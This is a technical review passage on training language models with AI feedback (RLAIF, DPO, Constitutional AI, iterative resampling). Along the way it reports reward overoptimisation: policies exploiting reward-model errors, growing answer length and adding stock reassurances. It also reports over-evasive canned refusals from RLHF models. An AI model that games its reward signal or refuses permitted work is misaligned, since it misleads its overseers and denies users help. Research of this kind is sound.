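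The reward model has a harder task than the judge, because it has to score each response without comparing it to another. It was also much smaller, since Lee and colleagues distilled PaLM 2 L into PaLM 2 XS, but this meant that scoring took less compute. Training the summarization policy took eight passes over roughly 117,000 Reddit posts. At one summary per post per pass, that makes more than 900,000 summaries, ten times the number of labeled pairs, and the reward model scored them all without the large judge.

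For the last step they used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. It samples a response, scores it, and makes it more probable if the score is above a learned estimate of the policy's usual score, or less probable if it is below. They gave the reward a weight of 0.95 and the KL penalty a weight of 0.05, a ratio of 19. In the exact solution from the first section, a reward gap of 0.36 would therefore multiply the odds of the better response by $e^{0.36\times 19}$, or about a thousand. Real training stops far short of the exact solution but moves toward it, so a judge that only slightly prefers one kind of answer can produce a policy that gives hardly any other kind.

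Developers therefore have to decide when to stop training. Lee and colleagues picked four high-scoring checkpoints from each run, used an off-the-shelf language model to judge how often each beat the SFT model, and read a dozen examples themselves. They chose the RLHF policies in the same way, so the human-feedback side of their comparison also relied a little on an AI judge.

### DPO on a fixed set of AI labels

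Developers can also skip the reward model and run DPO directly on the AI labels, including soft labels. In Frankel and colleagues' formulation, the loss is the same, except that $\Delta$ is now $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. With $\beta=0.1$, a label of 0.59 sets a target of 3.6 for that difference, so training pushes the odds of the first response over the second toward about 38 times their original value.

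A judge can score responses individually instead of comparing them directly. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, had a judge score four responses to each instruction this way, made pairs from the scores, and ran ordinary DPO on them. It found that this simple method gave better policies than more elaborate guidelines or ways of aggregating verdicts.

Training on fixed pairs can limit performance on difficult tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that carefully tuned PPO can beat DPO on harder preference data, especially when the policy has to find good responses that the dataset doesn't contain.

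### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues used AI feedback in two ways in Constitutional AI. They wanted to train a model without human labels for harmlessness so that it would refuse harmful requests and explain why. They started from a model that had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful and that often complied with harmful requests.

In the first stage, that model corrected its own answers. Bai and colleagues gave it a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, then asked it to criticise the answer according to one of their 16 principles and rewrite it. In one example, the user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app for it. The model's critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The revised answer advises against it and warns of legal trouble.

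They repeated this four times for each prompt, drawing a new principle each time. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and the later ones changed less. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when told to revise without a critique. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they may give some insight into how the model reached its revision.

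People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, and a language model generated the other 140,335. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on all the revised answers. To keep it useful, they also trained it on the helpful-only model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts. Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained by RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also less helpful than either.

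The first stage mostly prepared the model for the second. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy sometimes writes, and a helpful-only model rarely declines a request and explains why. After fine-tuning on revisions, the model wrote such answers often enough for a reward model to reward them.

The second stage was RLAIF. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of the 182,831 harmful prompts, and the judge chose the less harmful one. The judge was a pretrained model in the main version and the helpful RLHF model in the version with written reasoning. Bai and colleagues combined these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both. They then used that reward model for reinforcement learning, with the same prompts and nearly a million more model-generated ones.

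The reward model was therefore trained on a mix of labels, 57% from an AI and 43% from people. The AI labels judged harmlessness and the human labels judged helpfulness, so they rarely conflicted directly, but both affected the balance between helping and refusing. Human preferences had also been used earlier, to train the helpful model that wrote the revisions. Constitutional AI showed that AI labels could replace human ones for harmlessness, but it didn't test whether a model could learn to be helpful from AI labels alone.

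#### What the crowdworkers found

Crowdworkers evaluated the models in open-ended conversations, choosing between two models' responses to each message. This gave 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots of models at different points in training. Bai and colleagues converted the comparisons into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Only the difference between two Elo scores is meaningful.

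The RLAIF models were significantly more harmless than the RLHF models and the model from the first stage. They were also less harmful than the RLHF models at any given level of helpfulness. The RLAIF model trained with written reasoning seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained without it. The RLAIF models were almost never evasive, whereas the model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness often gave canned refusals such as "I can't answer that".

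This doesn't prove that AI labels are better than human ones, because the two sets of labels came from different instructions. When Anthropic collected its human harmlessness labels, it asked workers only which response was more or less harmful, and they often rewarded evasive answers. For the evaluation, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The RLHF model was therefore trained on labels that favoured evasion, then evaluated under instructions that penalized it. Bai and colleagues say this change probably lowered its score. The RLAIF models also started reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model, while the RLHF models started from a pretrained one.

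RLAIF models that were trained for too long responded too harshly to people who asked harmful questions, and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model clearly rejected the idea, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are". Such reassurance presumably won many comparisons when it suited the conversation, so the reward model scored it highly everywhere. Bai and colleagues call this overoptimisation, and they reduced it by rewording the principles and softening the labels, as described in the previous section.

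According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), basic RLAIF made models more harmless but sometimes less correct, which led Li and colleagues to propose Hybrid RLAIF, a mixture of human and AI feedback, in 2024.

### A direct comparison with RLHF

Lee and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the effect of the label source. For each of their three tasks, they trained an RLHF policy and an RLAIF policy of the same size, from the same SFT model, on the same pairs of responses. Human evaluators then saw about 2,000 prompts, each with responses from several policies. They ranked the responses without ties for summaries and helpful dialogue. For harmless dialogue, they marked each response as harmless or harmful, because many responses were equally safe. Three evaluators judged the responses to each prompt, and they agreed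 reasonably well.

| Measure | As rated | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |
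| Harmless responses: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses: SFT | 64% | 64% |

RLAIF and RLHF did not differ by a statistically significant amount on summaries or helpfulness, but RLAIF was significantly better than both RLHF and SFT on harmlessness.

The right-hand column corrects for people's tendency to prefer longer answers. The RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters, the RLHF summaries 161 and the SFT summaries 132. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts which of two responses wins from the ratio of their lengths, then used it to predict the result for responses of equal length. On summaries, this correction removed more than half of the advantage over SFT, which fell from 21 points above a tie to 9 for RLAIF and from 23 to 11 for RLHF. Both methods had evidently taught the policy to write longer summaries, and people had favored them for their length.

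The correction is imperfect because it assumes the regression captures the whole relationship between length and preference. A longer summary may be better because it covers more of the post, in which case the correction removes a real improvement. But the correction affected RLAIF and RLHF about equally, so the comparison between them holds with or without it.

On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither RLAIF nor RLHF improved meaningfully on SFT after Lee and colleagues corrected for length. The comparison therefore covers tasks on which RLHF was already known to work.

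Lee and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, and evaluators didn't rate the harmless policies for helpfulness. The harmlessness result, which looks like the strongest one for RLAIF, therefore measures only one side of the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" would score 100%. The RLAIF policy may have been better at recognising harm, or it may have declined more often, and the harmless rate doesn't show which.

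Lee and colleagues also read summaries from both policies and found most of them similar. The RLHF policy sometimes made up plausible details, such as a writer's age that the post didn't give, while the RLAIF policy sometimes produced run-on sentences or ended with a question that wasn't in the post. When evaluators rated 70 pairs blind for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the difference between the policies wasn't significant.

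The results justify using AI labels for tasks like these, given that an AI label cost about a tenth as much as a human one. They don't show that AI and human feedback are interchangeable in general. The policies were small, the summaries were short, and ordinary readers could tell a good answer from a bad one, which is harder when the answer is long and technical.

### Why less accurate reward models gave equally good policies

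This tie is odd because the reward models trained on AI labels did worse on every task when Lee and colleagues tested both kinds on held-out pairs that people had labeled.

| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% |

On two tasks, people liked policies trained with AI feedback as much as those trained with human feedback, and on harmlessness the policy trained with AI feedback was better. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately, which might be expected to produce policies that people like less.

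This is partly because the test favoured the human labels. The held-out pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and the same pool of raters had labelled both, following the same instructions. A reward model trained on human labels could therefore score higher by learning those raters' particular habits. Different people evaluated the final policies, so learning those habits would have helped less there.

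Or accuracy may have mattered, but too little for this experiment to detect. When Lee and colleagues used a much smaller judge, the summarization reward model was only 66.4% accurate, yet its policy still beat SFT in 68% of comparisons. The other two reward models were 79.3% and 74.2% accurate, and their policies had win rates of 73% and 71%. Win rate rose with accuracy, as expected, but a 13-point difference in accuracy came with only a 5-point difference in win rate. These results and the length-adjusted 47% in the direct comparison are consistent with a small real advantage for RLHF on summaries.

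The result for the two summarization policies from the previous section, which differed only in the prompt given to the judge, is harder to explain away. People preferred the policy trained on the more accurate labels, even though its reward model was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%).

Accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't show where a reward model makes its errors, which matters for reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues explain that errors on the highest-scoring responses matter most, because training drives the policy towards those responses. Two reward models that are both right 75% of the time can therefore lead to very different policies if one errs on mediocre responses and the other on the responses it scores highest.

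The other is how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to responses sampled from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE learn from the differences between them.

Suppose a policy writes summary A half the time and summary B half the time, where A is better, and almost never writes gibberish. One reward model gives A a score of 0.51, B 0.50 and gibberish −1. It ranks all three correctly, but the policy gets almost no signal to prefer A. A second reward model gives A 0.8, B 0.2 and gibberish 0.9. It ranks only one of the three pairs correctly, but its scores on this policy's responses have 3,600 times the variance, and the policy learns to write A much faster until it comes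 across gibberish, which this model scores highest.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Reducing the variance to a thousandth of its value raises this minimum time tenfold. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one, and that the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another. The proofs of these last two results use a simplified policy in which every response has its own adjustable parameter, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some experiments, a policy improved more when trained on an imperfect reward model with high variance than on the true reward.

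Reward variance may not explain the result in Lee and colleagues' experiment. They didn't report it, and soft labels should produce smaller score gaps than hard ones, which would have slowed the RLAIF policy down. The theory shows that policies can tie despite a gap in accuracy, but it doesn't show what caused this tie.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how much a reward model's accuracy matters. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy, and reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. In the DPO experiments of *AIR*, Llama 3.1 70B scored 84.0 on RewardBench as a judge, compared with 94.3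 for a specialised reward model, but the policy trained on Llama's labels did better by 1.4 points on average. By contrast, *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025), which trains the reward model on pairs in order of difficulty, reports both more accurate reward models and better policies than the other methods tested.

These findings are consistent if accuracy helps but other things matter too. A clearly worse reward model will usually produce a worse policy, as Curriculum-RLAIF suggests, but a difference of a few points on a test set is weak evidence of which policy will be better. Lee and colleagues concluded that the only reliable way to assess a reward model is to train a policy against it and have people evaluate the policy. Choosing between human and AI labels requires the same test.

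### Mixing human and AI labels

Human labels are less biased than AI labels but more expensive, so it seems natural to use both. Lee and colleagues tried this on summaries, training one reward model on a mix of human-labeled and AI-labeled comparisons. The resulting policy beat SFT 71% of the time, against 74% for a policy trained with human labels alone, and evaluators had no significant preference between the two policies. Lee and colleagues suggested that combining the labels might work better with far more AI labels than human ones, or with RLAIF as a warm-up before RLHF.

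Adding more AI labels has a drawback when both sources answer the same question. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two kinds of summary 70% of the time, but the judge prefers it only 40% of the time. If a fifth of the labels come from people, the average label for the shorter kind is

$$0.2\times 0.7+0.8\times 0.4=0.46,$$

and the reward model learns to prefer the longer kind. More AI labels would bring the average closer to 0.40. The human labels are in the dataset, but the judge outvotes them.

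Developers can make better use of the human labels by measuring the judge's bias with them. They have the judge label the same pairs and compare its labels with the human ones. In this example, the judge is 0.3 too low on average, and adding 0.3 to its verdicts gives the human figure of 0.7. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* applies this idea to DPO. It computes the DPO loss on the AI labels, then subtracts an estimate of the bias, which is the loss with AI labels minus the loss with human labels on the pairs that have both. It also reweights those pairs in case they come from a different source than the rest.

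The paper tested this on summaries, using a small judge that the researchers had deliberately biased towards length. The judge matched the target labels only 63% of the time, and a fifth of the pairs had clean labels. DPO beat the reference summaries 71.8% of the time when trained on the plain mixture, 74.6% with the correction, and 81.6% when all the labels were clean. The correction with 10% clean labels did at least as well as plain mixing with 30%. On dialogue the correction brought a similar gain, from 57.0% to 59.7%, but there the margins of error overlapped.

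Correcting for bias has a price. The correction comes from a small number of human labels, so it is noisy, and a noisy correction of a good judge can do more harm than the bias it removes. Frankel and colleagues therefore let the strength of the correction vary. At each training step they combine three gradients:

$$\hat g = g_{\text{AI}} + a\,\big(g_{\text{human}}-g_{\text{AI}}\big)+b\,\big(g_{\text{AI}}^{\text{new}}-g_{\text{AI}}\big).$$

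Here $g_{\text{human}}$ and $g_{\text{AI}}$ come from the human and AI labels on the same $n$ pairs, and $g_{\text{AI}}^{\text{new}}$ from the pairs that only the judge has labeled. With $a=1$ the combination has no bias. With $a=0$ and $b=1$ it ignores the human labels altogether. If AI labels are practically unlimited, the best choice is

$$a^*=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n},$$

where $B$ is the size of the bias that the judge introduces into the gradient, and $S$ is the part of the variance in the human gradient that the AI labels can't account for. Suppose $B^2=0.01$ and $S=1$. With 100 human labels $a^*$ is 0.5, so half of the bias should stay. With 10,000 it is 0.99, and the correction should be almost complete. The method estimates the two weights during training.

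Frankel and colleagues tested it on a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B. Humans labeled 5% of the pairs, and other reward models of varying quality labeled the rest. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs.

| AI labeler's agreement with people | Human labels only | Plain mixture | Adjustable correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
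| 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Plain mixing helped when the AI labeler agreed with people at least 74% of the time and hurt when it agreed 66% of the time or less. In this experiment, AI labels were worth adding only if they were clearly more accurate than the reward model that the human labels could produce alone. This may partly explain why Lee and colleagues gained nothing from adding AI labels. Their human labels covered the whole dataset and already gave a reward model with 79.3% accuracy, while their AI labeler agreed with people 78% of the time.

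The results in the last column are less certain. The labeler in the bottom row had a randomly initialised output layer and agreed with people no more often than random guessing would, yet the method gained five points with its labels. It also did better with the 74% labeler than with the 82% one. Some of its advantage must come from something other than information in the AI labels, such as steadier training or chance.

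Both papers also used substitutes for human labels in some experiments. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, the "human" labels for summaries and dialogue came from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, which was also one of the two models that evaluated the policies. Frankel and colleagues tested their method with DPO on UltraFeedback and treated its labels as human, but Liu and colleagues say the dataset consists of AI feedback. These experiments show that a few labels from a trusted source can correct many from a biased one, but not how well this works when the trusted source is a group of people who disagree.

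Methods of this kind also treat human labels as the truth, but those labels are sometimes wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), in which people and language models together curated a large preference dataset, found language models more efficient and more reliable than its human annotators on mathematics and code, because the annotators weren't experts in every kind of problem. On such pairs, correcting the judge towards the human labels would add errors. Pairs that were ambiguous or a matter of taste also came up repeatedly, and even trained annotators couldn't confidently say which response was better. For those pairs, a developer has to decide whose preferences the reward model should learn before measuring any judge's bias.

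## Resampling between rounds

Correcting a judge's bias improves the labels on a fixed set of responses. In one-round RLAIF, those responses all predate the policy's training, so they include few of the answers the policy learns to write during training. Iterative RLAIF adds such answers in every round.

### How a reward model goes stale

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers sampled from the SFT model, so its training loss depends mostly on errors on answers that the SFT model writes frequently, and hardly at all on errors on rare ones. Training the policy then changes how frequently it writes each answer, so answers that were rare can become common.

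The change also favours responses that the reward model overrates. By the exact solution in the first section, overrating a response by $\delta$ makes it $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely, relative to the others, as it would be with the correct score. With $\beta=0.1$, an error of half a point gives a factor of about 150. A response that was too rare for the reward model to learn to score correctly can therefore become common because its score is too high.

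The reward model is particularly weak at scoring high-reward responses. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical analysis of RLHF, explains that the initial model's responses mostly have low rewards, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the better responses the policy writes later.

### From weekly human labels to automatic rounds

Anthropic ran into this problem with human labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues found that their reward models became less reliable at higher scores, and they blamed a lack of data at those scores. To fix this, they trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its responses. They mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models and policies on the mixture, and repeated the process. According to *Iterative Preference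 Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both Anthropic and the developers of Meta's Llama 2 typically did this once a week. The Llama 2 team began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout.

Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, which would make the new comparisons less informative. Bai, Jones and colleagues partly avoided this by collecting responses from several snapshots at once, from different rounds and different points in training.

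They also tested whether the improvement came from the new responses or just from having more data. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from their early models, and another on an equally large set split evenly among responses from those models, responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and responses from the later policies. Everything else was the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is strong evidence because people judged the result and the amount of data was equal, but it covers only helpfulness and doesn't separate the effect of the later policies from that of picking the best of several responses.

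The newer comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model matched human preferences on 74% of the pairs from the early models, 70% of the best-of-several pairs and 67% of the pairs from the later policies. The difference between two responses is subtler when both are good, and an AI judge faces the same difficulty as the policy improves.

Collecting human labels in every round is slow and expensive. In Constitutional AI (December 2022), Bai and colleagues proposed collecting AI labels in each round instead and updating the reward model to keep it "on the same distribution as the policy produces". They wrote that with AI feedback "we can fully automate the process", but they left this to future work and used a single round of AI labels in their own experiments.

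### The algorithm

Iterative RLAIF starts with an SFT model $\pi_0$, a set of prompts and a judge. Round $k$ has these steps:

1. The latest policy, $\pi_{k-1}$, writes two responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The judge compares the two responses and gives a label.
3. Developers combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds. They can pool everything, keep only the newest comparisons, or draw a sample from each round.
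4. They fit a new reward model $r_k$ to the combined data.
5. They choose the model from which training starts and the reference model for the KL penalty. Either can be the SFT model, the latest policy, or a mixture of earlier policies.
6. They train the policy against $r_k$, which gives $\pi_k$.
7. They return to step 1, or stop if the policy is no longer improving on held-out prompts.

Iterative DPO leaves out the reward model. Developers sample and judge pairs as before, then run DPO on them, usually with the latest policy as both the starting point and the reference. The loss in round $k$ is then the ordinary DPO loss with $\pi_{k-1}$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

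The preference pairs become outdated during each round, even though there is no reward model that could. The policy generates the pairs at the start of the round and then changes as it trains on them, so they are fully on-policy only for the first update. Shorter rounds keep the pairs closer to the current policy, and in the limiting case, new responses are judged at every training step.

### An example with three kinds of answer

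Suppose an SFT model gives answer A to a prompt 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%. The scores that match the judge's preferences are 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C, and $\beta$ is 1. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a 3. Of 1,000 pairs sampled from the SFT model, only about 20 contain C, so the data did little to prevent this mistake.

The table shows what exact optimisation does in the first round and in a second round where the reward model has learned the true scores.

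| Policy | A | B | C | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.38 |
| After round 1, with C wrongly at +3 | 0.322 | 0.570 | 0.108 | 0.46 |
| After round 2, SFT model as reference | 0.361 | 0.637 | 0.002 | 0.63 |
| After round 2, round-1 policy as reference | 0.169 | 0.810 | 0.021 | 0.79 |

In round 1 the policy improves slightly because B becomes more common, but C becomes almost eleven times as common as before. The policy's average score under the reward model is 0.89, nearly twice its true average.

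The same mistake makes C easier to study. If the new policy writes another 1,000 pairs, about 204 will contain C. About 12 of these compare two Cs and are uninformative, but the other 192 compare C with A or B. The judge prefers A to C 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, so a reward model fitted to these labels should move C below both.

Resampling works less well when the reward model's mistake is very large. If the reward model had given C a score of 10, the round-1 policy would have written C more than 99% of the time. About 985 of the next 1,000 pairs would then have compared C with itself, and only 15 would have compared it with a better answer, fewer than in the first round. Anthropic's use of several snapshots helps because an earlier snapshot still writes A and B.

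### Fixed and moving references

With the true scores, round 2 cuts C to 0.002 if the reference is still the SFT model. If the reference is the round-1 policy, C stays at 0.021, twice its original share. The exact solution explains why. When each round uses the previous policy as its reference, $\pi_k$ is proportional to $\pi_{k-1}\,e^{r_k/\beta}$. Substituting the same formula for $\pi_{k-1}$, and so on back to the SFT model, gives

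$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(x,y)+r_2(x,y)+\dots+r_K(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The rewards from all the rounds add up, including the wrong ones. In the example, C's rewards over the two rounds total 3 − 1 = 2 points and B's total 1 + 1 = 2, so B is still 39 times as common as C, as it was in the SFT model. Later rounds with correct scores would reduce the effect of the mistake, and a third round would lower C's probability to 0.003. The effect of the 10-point mistake would last much longer. After a second round with the true scores, the policy would still write C 96% of the time.

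If the reward model is the same in every round, the sum is $K\,r(x,y)$, and

$$\frac{K\,r(x,y)}{\beta}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/K}.$$

$K$ rounds with the same reward give the same policy as a single round with the penalty reduced to $\beta/K$. For example, three rounds at $\beta=0.3$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta=0.1$. Moving the reference therefore weakens the penalty even if the new data doesn't change the reward model.

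The policy with the moving reference has the best average score in the table because its penalty was effectively halved, though the old mistake slightly reduced the gain. A single round with the true scores, the SFT model as reference and $\beta=0.5$ would have reached 0.83, with almost no C.

With a fixed reference, $\pi_k$ is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{r_k/\beta}$, and the earlier rewards drop out. Under exact optimisation, another round can change the result only by changing the reward estimate, so earlier policies matter only for the data they supplied. Real training stops short of the exact solution, so the starting model also matters.

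The exact solution of DPO has the same form, so iterative DPO with a moving reference also adds up preferences. A fair comparison of three rounds with one should therefore include a single round with a smaller $\beta$. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) shows this accumulation in practice. Its preference pairs were made without a judge, taking the preferred answers from a model that already had some trait and the rejected ones from the original model. When each cycle of DPO continued from the previous model, two of the traits tested grew stronger and became extreme in some runs.

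### A test of four rounds

In steps 3 to 5 of the algorithm, developers choose how to combine the data, which reward model to use, and where to start the policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested these choices systematically in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their experiment is in effect iterative RLAIF, because a model with 7 billion parameters provided the labels in place of human raters, though they present the work as a study of RLHF.

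The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the judge labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy trained for 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL penalty was very weak ($\beta=0.0001$), so the policy could drift a long way. Every 300 steps, Wolf and colleagues scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the reward model and the judge. They ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

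The same 7-billion-parameter model gave both the labels and the final scores. The experiment therefore measures the gap between the reward model and the judge. It can't show whether people would have liked the responses, because a policy that exploited a flaw in the judge would have received a high score.

That gap narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the judge's scores collapsed below zero once the KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200. When the policy restarted from the SFT model in each round, the fourth-round scores stayed above zero even at that divergence. Gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four in every setting.

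Average scores can hide errors on the few highest-scoring responses, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of the reward model's scores with the judge's. Within each round, the two distributions came closer and then moved apart as the policy began to produce text unlike the training data. A new reward model also becomes less accurate as the policy changes, though more slowly than the first one did.

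#### Combining the data

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because by the fourth round the pool was four times as large as a single round's set. Using only the newest comparisons was less effective but still gave a large improvement over the first round. That gain must come from the new responses, because the number of labels was the same. A sample of the same size drawn from all rounds did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone.

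Pooling also keeps the old pairs, which preserve information about answers the policy no longer writes. In the three-answer example, once the policy stops writing C, new pairs no longer contain it, and a reward model trained only on those pairs could overrate C again.

#### Combining the reward models

Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models in use by averaging the scores of all the models so far, taking the lowest score, or averaging the models' parameters. With the small reward models, none of these methods clearly beat using the newest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did considerably better and came close to pooling the data by round four. Both methods need every reward model to score every response during training, so they take more compute with each round.

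#### Restarting the policy

Starting from the SFT model in every round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average judge scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's responses becoming too uniform after prolonged training. The KL penalty was also relative to each round's starting model, so the reference moved with the policy. This looks like the large mistake in the three-answer example, where the next round's pairs contain little contrast and the reference keeps the policy close to the bad answer.

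A compromise is to start each round from parameters partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy. This method improved steadily over the rounds and worked better with the larger reward model, but runs that had overoptimised badly didn't recover. Restarting discards any useful progress the policy has made, so the policy has to relearn it each round. With more training or larger models, that loss might matter more than it did here.

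### Iterative DPO with an outside judge

Most iterative DPO methods update the reference model every round. This was the riskiest option in Wolf and colleagues' test, but it has raised benchmark scores considerably. The usual benchmark is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4-class model compares a policy's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the policy would win if both models' answers were equally long.

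Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. Their judge was an existing 34-billion-parameter reward model that had been trained on GPT-4's rankings and stayed fixed throughout. From the second round on, they added a length penalty to the DPO loss.

In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. For each prompt, it scored five responses from the policy and one of its own on a six-point scale. They kept only pairs in which the winner scored at least 5 and the loser was clearly worse. They also mixed in up to 30% of the previous round's pairs, and half that share of the pairs from the round before that.

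In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt this method and ran it on two other models. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent.

| Policy | Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 7B (Liu, Zhou and colleagues) | 34B reward model | 17.7 | 29.4 | 42.1 | 50.5 |
| Orca-2.5 7B (Rosset and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 10.8 | 9.0 | 14.6 | 21.8 |
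| Llama 3.1 8B (Tsai and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 31.7 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tsai and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | 31.7 | 37.4 | 40.0 | 40.1 |
| Mistral 7B (Tsai and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 6.8 | 9.9 | 13.6 | 18.4 |
| Mistral 7B (Tsai and colleagues) | Mistral Large | 6.8 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

The opponent was GPT-4 Turbo in the first two rows and GPT-4o in the others, so the levels aren't comparable between those groups. The Orca run used about 100,000 prompts a round and continued for three more rounds, reaching 33.1.

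These numbers probably overstate the improvement. In Tsai and colleagues' main runs, GPT-4o wrote some of the candidate answers, judged all of them, served as the opponent and decided which model had won, so some of the gain may come from learning to write like GPT-4o. They also trained each configuration only once, and the choice between two learning rates changed win rates against an older GPT-4 model by 5 to 10 points, more than most of the differences between rounds.

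Answers can also get longer over successive rounds. Without a length penalty, Liu, Zhou and colleagues' policy wrote answers of about 5,600 characters by the third round, nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. Its raw win rate was 57.6%, but its length-controlled win rate was 45.5%. The answers from Tsai and colleagues' Mistral model grew from 1,375 characters to 7,506. A small preference for longer answers adds up when the reference model is updated each round, and a fixed judge with that preference never corrects the growth.

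#### What the Nash game adds

Direct Nash Optimization also has a theoretical motive. A reward model can't represent a preference cycle, so Rosset and colleagues define the reward of a response as the probability that the judge prefers it to one sampled from the current policy:

$$r_k(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{k-1}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

This reward changes between rounds even though the judge doesn't. Suppose the judge always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the policy mostly writes A, then C has the highest reward. Once C becomes common, B has the highest reward. No answer keeps the highest reward for good. But if a policy writes each answer a third of the time, no other policy beats it more than half the time. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. With exact updates, the average of the policies over all the rounds converges to it.

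The practical version drops most of this. It replaces the win probabilities with ratings on a scale and runs ordinary DPO on the pairs whose ratings differ widely. Tsai and colleagues note that the guarantees don't apply to this version, and they didn't test whether it handles cycles. The benchmark gains are therefore evidence for iterative DPO with carefully selected pairs, not for the game-theoretic argument.

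### How much of the gain comes from resampling

Iterative methods often change several things at once, so a better result after three rounds doesn't prove that new samples caused it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that more passes over the first round's pairs brought no significant gain, while new rounds did. They also tried three values of $\beta$, the smallest a tenth of the largest, so the weaker effective penalty probably doesn't explain the difference. But their first-round pairs came from a dataset of other models' answers, so the later pairs were both new and the first to contain the policy's own responses.

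*AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested some of these factors separately and found that the source of the responses mattered more than which of two judges labeled them. Each comparison used a single round of DPO on the same prompts. Replacing GPT-4's labels with those of PairRM, a ranking model, hardly changed the length-controlled win rate, from 20.4% to 20.8%. Then replacing other models' responses with the policy's own, also ranked by PairRM, raised it to 23.7%.

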